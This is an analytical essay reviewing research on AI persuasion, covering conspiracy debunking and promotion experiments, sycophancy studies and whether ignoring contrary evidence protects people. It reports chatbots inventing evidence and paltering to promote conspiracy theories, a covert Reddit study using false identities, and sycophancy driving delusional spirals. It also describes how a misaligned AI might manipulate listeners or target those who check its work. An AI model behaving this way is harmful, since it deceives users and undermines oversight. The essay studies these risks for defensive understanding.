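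In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI systems that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that one candidate used such a system despite being "personally pretty against AI". But few voters may respond. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Chen and colleagues found that about 5 percentage points of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If text conversations had the same lasting effect on everyone who replied, texting 100,000 people would produce about 1,700 replies and change about 85 minds.

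Tadepalli argues that the overall election result shows no sign of AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and Democrats outperformed their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because watching an AI-generated advertisement is very different from arguing with an AI, and an election has so many causes that a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

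Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely they spread. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. So someone persuaded by an AI will probably return to something close to her old opinion even without a policy of discounting contrary evidence. Nobody yet knows whether daily conversations with a persuader could sustain or increase the effect.

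One experiment suggests that AI can be at least as persuasive outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, since real manipulators lie too. But people on that forum had asked to hear the other side, which most voters haven't.

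Not listening may therefore be the kind of discounting that works. The 98% of voters who didn't reply to the campaign's texts were safe from its chatbot, however persuasive it was, without having to find flaws in its arguments. They would also have missed a true correction, but most of them probably had other things to do and weren't protecting a belief. People who already agreed with the campaign presumably ignored it as well. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers persuasion easy compared with getting someone's attention.

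This protection disappears when people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots every week, so a persuader who controlled one would already have its users' attention. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and hears that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. People whose job is to check an AI's work can't refuse to listen to it, and they may be a misaligned AI's main targets.

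### How near is persuasion beyond the human range?

In text conversations about policy, AI has already moved people about 40% further than the most persuasive human tested. That is a narrow task, though, and a superhuman persuader in the fuller sense would also have to be better at things like winning someone's trust over several months or building a movement. Linch thinks AI can go well beyond the best humans at this broader kind of persuasion and is reasonably likely to do so soon. But after reports in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch came to think this was somewhat less likely to happen before AI research was fully automated.

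Simple methods have worked well, which is one reason to expect rapid improvement. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of 12 or more possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent the listener that reply. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

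Experiments may also understate what AI can already do, because researchers seldom let it use every method available to a manipulator. When OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's written arguments, the ratings put them at about the 78th percentile of human arguments, compared with the 98th percentile it reached on the real forum, where it could lie. Those are different measures, so lying may not explain the whole gap.

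There are also reasons to expect slower progress. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain only 1.6 points, and one trained with a hundred times as much would gain 3.2. People may also have psychological limits on how far a conversation can move them.

In the same paper, they suggested that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information quickly. Within a year, their own experiments showed that it had. But this advantage has a limit, because an AI that already writes 294 words per reply would gain little by writing 3,000 that nobody reads. To become much more persuasive, it would probably have to choose its facts better or rely on something other than facts. A listener who has learned to distrust large numbers of claims might then be unprepared for a persuader who says little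 and has been her friend for a year.

### How to test a discounting rule

No participant in these experiments had a discounting rule to follow, so nobody knows whether one would have helped. Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make them discount what it says. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were chatting with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that called itself an AI and one that claimed to be human. But Science News reports that people familiar with how AI models work are less susceptible, possibly because they expect mistakes.

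A proper test would use factual questions with known answers, so that researchers could tell whether a change of mind brought someone closer to the truth. Participants would say how likely they thought each answer was, and would earn more for accurate estimates. An AI would then argue for the right answer in half of the conversations and a wrong one in the other half, while a control group chatted about something else.

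The researchers would randomly assign participants to different rules, or to no rule. Some would ignore anything that contradicted their first answer, and others would count it at half strength. A third group would treat the whole conversation as one piece of evidence from a source that might have argued the same way whichever answer was right. Others would be free to skip the conversation. If people told to ignore contradictions still moved further than the control group, that would show they couldn't follow the rule.

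The researchers could then measure how often people who followed each rule accepted true and false corrections. In the Covid-19 experiments, people had no rule and accepted about 75% of true corrections from a single adviser and about 51% of false ones. Suppose a rule cut these to 60% and 30%. When contradicted, people who followed it would be right more often than people without a rule only if fewer than about 58% of the contradictions were true. The experiment would therefore show how reliable an AI has to be before the rule does more harm than good.

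The test should also include a follow-up several months later, in case the rule only prevents changes of mind that would have faded anyway. In some conversations, the experimenters should tell the AI which rule its listener is using, because a clever persuader could start by agreeing with someone who ignores evidence against her beliefs and never openly contradict her.

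## Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, and for them

Two sets of experiments with conspiracy theories come close to testing discounting. In the first, a chatbot argued against theories that participants believed, nearly all of which were false. In the second, a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories with some participants and for them with others. None of the participants were following a discounting rule, but we can work out which of them it would have helped.

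### Talking believers out of a theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe in their own words a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated how sure they were of it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The believers then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model. With 60% of them, the model argued against the theory and answered the evidence they had given. With the rest, it discussed firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.

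Arguing with the chatbot lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. These drops were about a fifth of the starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the chatbot ended with belief below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Their belief had not recovered ten days or two months later. The policy conversations in Hackenburg's experiments had lost most of their effect when people answered again, but that was five to ten months later, so the two results may not conflict.

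A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants, roughly two dozen people, had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot had the same instructions to argue against these, but it didn't significantly lower belief in them. This is encouraging because it suggests that the chatbot's success depended partly on the theories being false, though the estimate is very uncertain with so few people.

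In June 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the analysis had not applied the screening rules the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The original researchers released corrected data in September as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analysis now covers 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still finds a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The more detailed figures come from the original analysis and may have changed slightly.

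### What does the work

Facts seem to matter most. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) cites that experiment as evidence that factual content drives the effect. It also found that debunking worked on antisemitic theories. This fits the finding that AI is most persuasive about policy when it makes many factual claims.

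Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether appealing to people's values would help. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. A chatbot that tailored its arguments to their values did no better than one that tailored its information, though both did better than just telling people they were wrong.

Presenting facts in conversation also seems to make them more persuasive. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, points out that earlier research on corrections had to rely mostly on fixed texts, which can't address a reader's own evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 people in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting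 more than reading a fact sheet did.

Whether people think the speaker is an AI makes little difference. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant difference, among 955 people, between those told the chatbot was an AI and those told it was a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a 2026 experiment with a similar design, concludes that chatbots succeed "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". So if people discount what a machine tells them, they don't discount it enough to stop it from correcting their beliefs.

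A reputation for political bias matters more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a 2026 experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. It argued for the consensus view among academic economists and was instructed not to make up evidence. It was less persuasive to people who had been led to see it as politically biased. Distrust of the source worked as a defence here, but mostly against sound information.

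### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In all but one experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The study had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated chat.

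| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

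A chatbot that was free to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after talking with standard GPT-4o, which made up evidence. Debunking more often led to large changes in belief. The first chatbot in the table moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, and 7% when it argued for it.

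Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and barely affected debunking. The rise was smaller partly because, in about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and belief fell by 14 points. Often it had begun listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote even without an instruction to be truthful, and lowered belief in them by 14 points.

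Accurate claims can still mislead. When the truthful version of GPT-4o did promote a theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard version. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues call this use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering".

After hearing a case for a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have lied to them. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims. Belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started among participants who had talked to the chatbot without safeguards, and 3.2 points below among those who had talked to the standard one. The person who had been 99% sure about the chemicals dropped to 10%.

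These were very good conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, from a system that had read the whole conversation and the first chatbot's secret instructions. People misled by a real manipulator will usually get no such notice, and Nyhan's work on political misperceptions suggests that few people see the corrections meant for them.

Participants who talked to the newer models also wrote social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share them. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory raised it by no more than 9 points with any model, although it changed people's private beliefs by about as much as debunking did. People may want to be surer of a claim before they repeat it in public, since being wrong could embarrass them. If so, a high threshold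 for acting protected them somewhat even after the chatbot had changed their beliefs.

### What resistance looks like

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts of the 2024 experiments and report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that the people most invested in a theory often resisted the chatbot. This matches the original results, in which the chatbot lowered belief by only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to how they saw the world.

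Being invested in a theory is different from being sure of it. In the election experiments, the most convinced participants changed their views the most, perhaps because they had the most room to change.

In most of the quoted objections, participants gave reasons not to believe the chatbot rather than answering its evidence. Some thought it was naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Another said it took anything in writing as the truth, and a third didn't accept government sources as proof of openness. Several thought liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. Others just wanted to stop, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

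Some of these are reasonable grounds for lowering a likelihood ratio. For example, officials might well deny a plot whether or not there was one. But that objection applies only to evidence from officials. It doesn't answer a chatbot's explanation of how water vapour from a jet engine freezes into a white trail, which anyone can check in a physics textbook.

The complaint about liberal programmers is partly fair. If chatbots do lean left, even a liberal who doubts the theory has reason to distrust the chatbots' answers about elections. But that lean wouldn't explain why a chatbot answers that the moon landing was real. A believer who cites the lean to dismiss that answer too is probably discounting it because it contradicts their priors, and finding a reason afterwards.

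Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversations may have strengthened some of these people's beliefs, or taught them to distrust the next chatbot. The first worry is hard to settle from transcripts. Costello and colleagues estimated that belief fell on average in every subgroup they examined, and backfire effects are rare in other research, but a few people could still have become surer. The second worry seems to me more serious than the evidence so far can show, because nobody studied these people's later conversations.

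### Whose prior was right?

All the participants in the 2024 experiments believed their theories, so if they had ignored whatever contradicted their existing views, none would have changed their minds. That rule would have protected the two dozen or so who believed in a real conspiracy, but kept nearly everyone else from being corrected.

The rule fully protects a firm non-believer from a chatbot that promotes a false theory, because she ignores the chatbot and keeps her true belief. But the later experiments left out firm believers and firm non-believers. For people who were unsure, the rule's effect would have depended on which way they leaned.

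For example, suppose one person is 30% sure of a theory, another is 70% sure, and a chatbot can move either of them by 13 points.

| Belief before | What the chatbot argues | Belief after, without the rule | Belief after, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Against the theory | 17% | 17% |
| 30% | For the theory | 43% | 30% |
| 70% | Against the theory | 57% | 70% |
| 70% | For the theory | 83% | 83% |

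The average of the four final beliefs is 50% with or without the rule. If the theory is false, the rule prevents 13 points of error in the first person's belief, but also 13 points of correction in the second person's. It doesn't protect the second person from the lying chatbot either, because that chatbot is telling her what she already suspects. The rule has no effect on someone who starts at exactly 50%, because no evidence contradicts her view.

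So the rule works well only if the people who use it are mostly right to begin with, as non-believers in conspiracy theories are. Costello and colleagues had an AI with web access check the theories that participants named, and it rated 91% of them false and 2% true. The AI would probably also rate a theory false if it described a successful cover-up, so the real share of true theories may be a little higher, but it would still be far smaller than the share of false ones.

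A believer could use that figure too. If nine in ten of the conspiracy theories that people find plausible are false, she has a reason to start with a low prior for her own and to be wary of a chatbot that supports it. That would have helped participants whether the chatbot argued for their theory or against it. But it isn't the same as discounting evidence that contradicts her priors, because it requires her to doubt a theory she already believes.

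Most people's resistance doesn't seem to be selective in this way. Across the four later experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. General wariness of chatbots would therefore have led people to reject some corrections as well as some lies.

### Telling the two chatbots apart

Participants couldn't rely on their impressions of the chatbot. The GPT-4o that promoted conspiracy theories received higher ratings than the one that debunked them, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much new information it gave. Participants also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it was confirming something they already half believed. The two chatbots seemed about equally unbiased to them.

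The misleading conversations even raised people's trust in AI. On a seven-point scale, it rose by 0.52 after the chatbot without safeguards promoted a theory, and by 0.37 after it debunked one. Stafford argued in *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025) that people will stop trusting models that lie to them, so persuasion through facts should favour the truth in the long run. That may be right if people find out about the lies, but a manipulator won't reveal them, and these participants gave their ratings before anyone told them they had been misled.

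Checking claims works better. Suppose a woman is talking to a standard GPT-4o and thinks it equally likely to be promoting conspiracy theories or debunking them. She checks five of its claims, picked at random. If 22.8% of a promoter's claims are false and 4.5% of a debunker's are, and the errors are scattered evenly, she has a 73% chance of catching a promoter in at least one falsehood and a 21% chance of catching a debunker. If she finds at least one, she should be 78% sure that she is talking to a promoter.

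This test doesn't depend on her opinion of the theory, but it has two weaknesses. One is that debunkers can lie too. The chatbot without safeguards made false claims 12% of the time when it argued *against* conspiracy theories, nearly all of which were false. Catching a lie is a reason to stop relying on the speaker, but it doesn't show that the speaker's conclusion is wrong.

The test also fails against a careful manipulator. When GPT-4o had to be truthful, 5.9% of its claims were false when it promoted theories and 4.0% when it debunked them. If the woman found an error among five claims, she could be only 59% sure that she was talking to a promoter. To catch paltering, she would have to look for what the chatbot had left out.

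She could ask it for the best evidence on the other side. An honest adviser should be able to give a fair answer, and a model that has to stick to the facts may end up undermining a false theory it is arguing for, as GPT-4o sometimes did. But none of these experiments tested asking for the other side, and a manipulator could raise a few weak objections and rebut them. The original debunking chatbot was one-sided too. Its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" people to give up their theory, whatever it was, so its disagreement alone was no evidence that the theory was false.

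Knowing a chatbot's instructions would help a great deal, since some of these chatbots were allowed to invent evidence and others were told not to. But an ordinary user can't see those instructions, and a chatbot that is allowed to lie can also lie about its purpose. A general warning does little, since the chatbots in the later experiments persuaded participants even though the consent form had told them that the information they saw might not be accurate. Costello and colleagues suggest that operators could publish their chatbots' instructions, which would be useful if someone independent could confirm that the chatbots were using them.

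The most promising check is to show the conversation to another AI. In the last of the later experiments, every participant had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o looked for false claims in the first. This reversed the effect of the chatbots that had promoted conspiracy theories and left the effect of the debunkers in place. So the second AI distinguished between them fairly well, whatever the participant had believed beforehand. However, it had access to the first chatbot's instructions, which an ordinary user couldn't provide. The user would also need to choose the second AI independently, because a manipulator who recommends a fact-checker may control it too.

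## Chatbots that agree with the user

Discounting contrary evidence does not protect people from a persuader who agrees with them. Suppose a woman is 60% sure of a claim and hears five arguments for it and five against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If she weighs all ten, they cancel out and she stays at 60%. If she ignores the five against, her odds rise from 3:2 to 96:2, making her 98% sure.

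The result is the same whether or not the claim is true. If the woman started out well calibrated and has a hundred beliefs like this, forty of them are false, and she will now be 98% sure of each of those forty.

A chatbot that left out the five opposing arguments could have the same effect on a listener who doesn't discount evidence. Such an omission is one form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. A listener who discounts the evidence against her belief filters it out herself, as a sycophantic chatbot would.

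### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot took their side rated their own behaviour about one point closer to "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Because the other chatbot criticized people, the experiment can't separate the effect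 of the flattery from that of the criticism.

Agreement can also affect political views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Chatbots instructed to validate people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots instructed to challenge them did the reverse. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

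Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that ordinary chatbots, without instructions to flatter, had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. Their own experiment gives the best reason to doubt that everyday sycophancy makes people more extreme. In it, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after talking with a chatbot for a few minutes.

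The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't talked to a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann's suggested explanation is that users discount the flattery they are used to and learn from the rest.

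People converged more when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed their view, and those are the arguments they would ignore under a discounting rule. Suppose the woman who is 60% sure hears five arguments for her view and three against, about the mix the ordinary chatbot gave. If she takes them all at face value, she rises to 86%. If she allows for the chatbot's slant, she should end up lower than that. If she ignores the three opposing arguments, she is back at 98%.

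The effects of longer use are also mixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than those with a neutral one. But when another 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people welcome flattery more when discussing a quarrel than when discussing an investment.

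### Certainty without discovery

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people who are trying to find something out. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, said how sure they were, and got another example from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which refutes it.

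| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random examples didn't find the rule either, but they learned that they hadn't found it. A participant who ignored any example that contradicted her guess would have learned neither the rule nor that her guess was wrong.

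Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why this can happen to someone without any bias. Suppose a chatbot makes up examples that fit whatever the user has just guessed, and the user thinks the examples come from the real world. Users' confidence in a claim will on average stay the same, but each user will drift toward certainty. If a hundred users each start out 60% sure of a claim, about sixty will become certain that it is true and about forty that it is false, whether or not it is true.

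### The ideal reasoner who spirals

After long conversations with chatbots, some people have come to believe that they made a great mathematical discovery or that they live in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether this happens only to people who reason carelessly.

The simulated user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question and gets information only from the chatbot. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently assigns to it. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one, and tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has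 just stated, and makes it up if necessary. She updates by Bayes' rule, giving each report a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. When every reply was sycophantic, this happened in half the conversations. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

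This user calculates perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore tried two remedies. The first, stopping the chatbot from inventing facts, helped, but the user still spiralled more often as sycophancy increased, because the chatbot could choose between two true facts. If she states the false opinion, the chatbot can report a fact that favours it 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time.

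The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her work out how much. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she could usually detect the sycophancy. Combining the two remedies didn't eliminate the risk. Chatbots that stuck to the facts misled informed users more often than those that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

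The remaining risk is small, though. The informed user is calibrated because she reasons correctly about every chatbot she might meet, so averaged over all of them, she can become 99% sure of the falsehood only about 1% of the time. The high rates in the model come from users who trust a flatterer completely.

A discounting rule would make matters much worse, because a user who follows it can spiral even if the chatbot isn't sycophantic. Suppose she starts out 60% sure of the falsehood and ignores every report that contradicts it. Eleven supporting reports will take her past 99%, and an impartial chatbot will supply that many in about 28 rounds.

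*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against a user's delusion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed similar logs and found that a user's delusional messages were easier to predict when the chatbot's earlier ones were taken into account. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the user and the chatbot reinforced each other. A sample of 19 people who came forward because they were harmed also can't show how common such spirals are.

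### A persuader who knows the rule

The chatbots in these studies had no conclusion to promote. A persuader that had one, and knew that its listener ignored evidence contradicting her beliefs, could use that rule against her.

It could begin by agreeing with her. In experiments, people trusted agreeable chatbots more, thought them less biased and were more willing to use them again. It is less clear whether that trust makes people easier to persuade of something new. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, says that an AI might use the rapport it has built to persuade someone more effectively, but gives no measurement of this. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a similar effect and found no evidence that flattery made people more willing to accept critical information. However, the conversations in their study lasted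 about three minutes, which is very little time to build trust.

The persuader could also approach the belief indirectly, in steps too small to seem like contradiction. Suppose the woman who is 95% sure that her tap water is safe would be only 40% sure without last year's inspection. The AI never says the water is unsafe. Over several weeks, it convinces her that inspectors, about whom she has no firm opinion, make up their results. She then stops treating the inspection as evidence, and her confidence drops to about 40%.

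Each remark about the inspectors was technically contrary evidence, because it made safe water a little less likely. But to notice this, she would have to work out what everything she hears implies for everything she believes. Once her confidence that the water is safe falls below 50%, the rule makes her ignore evidence that it is safe. She is now 60% sure that the water is unsafe, so hearing five arguments on each side will make her 98% sure.

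This gradual method is conjecture. The sycophancy experiments kept each chatbot's behaviour the same throughout, so they don't show whether people would follow a chatbot that slowly changed direction.

Finally, the persuader could teach her to distrust outside critics before she hears from them. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. For example, the AI might say, "The water company will tell you the tests were clean. They always say that." If she believes this, the company's statement will have a likelihood ratio of 1, because she expects to hear it whether or not the water is safe. The statement may even raise her trust in the AI, which predicted it correctly.

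That last step is a mistake, because even someone who says something false can predict that critics will object. But the warning may still be good advice. For example, a doctor helps a patient by warning them that a quack will call the treatment poison. The warning's value depends on whether the critics would object even if the claim were true, which the listener can't learn from the warning.

The experiments don't directly test preemption, in which a chatbot warns users about counterevidence before they encounter it. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs dismissed counterevidence after users brought it up. Still, people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought the chatbots that challenged them were biased, even though no one had warned them. This persuader would have little need to warn a listener who already ignores contradiction.

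### Only for hostile persuaders?

A defender of discounting could reply that the rule was meant only for hostile persuaders, and that nobody proposes to use it on a friend or an aligned adviser.

If the listener knows that a persuader is hostile, she should discount its arguments for her beliefs as well as those against them, so she doesn't need a special rule for evidence that contradicts her. If she doesn't know, she has to guess, and whether the persuader agrees with her will probably influence her guess. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who go by that impression will discount what an adviser says when it corrects them, but not what a flattering chatbot says.

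A chatbot that contradicts the user may even be more trustworthy than one that agrees. Suppose half the chatbots a woman might meet are honest and disagree with her on one question in five, and the other half are manipulators who always agree at first. A chatbot that contradicts her on the first question must be honest, while one that agrees has a 56% chance of being a manipulator. Outside this example, some manipulators will contradict the user immediately, so disagreement doesn't prove that a chatbot is honest.

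Many chatbots also fit neither description. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other AI models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of those models. Such a chatbot can mislead people without being hostile.

A chatbot may still influence people who correctly suspect it of agreeing too readily. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less, but the banner didn't reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to make amends. Warnings may work better against a chatbot that openly argues for a position. *A light-touch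 AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave people some protection when they read it before talking to an AI that tried to change their views.

A listener can also avoid telling the chatbot what she thinks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot's first reply favoured whichever side the user said she leaned toward. She could ask a neutral question, or ask twice in separate conversations, claiming to lean a different way each time, and compare the answers. This should expose a chatbot that only mirrors the user's stated opinion, but a persuader who has talked to her for months already knows what she believes.

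## When the AI is right: a proof against expectation, and questions without proofs

For decades, many computer scientists expected someone to find a much faster method for multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method is as fast as many had hoped. Someone who ignored all evidence against her beliefs would wrongly go on expecting one that fast. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author, but nobody can check a moral argument that way, and even an AI with good intentions might persuade people of a mistaken one.

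### What the experts expected

The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications, so doubling *n* means about eight times as much work. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the computer has to produce all *n*² numbers in the answer.

People assumed for centuries that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices had to grow as n³, according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. His method saves work at every level when a large matrix is split into four blocks, and each block into four smaller ones. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible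 that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records that followed.

| Method | Exponent | Extra work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 5.19 times |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.3712 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

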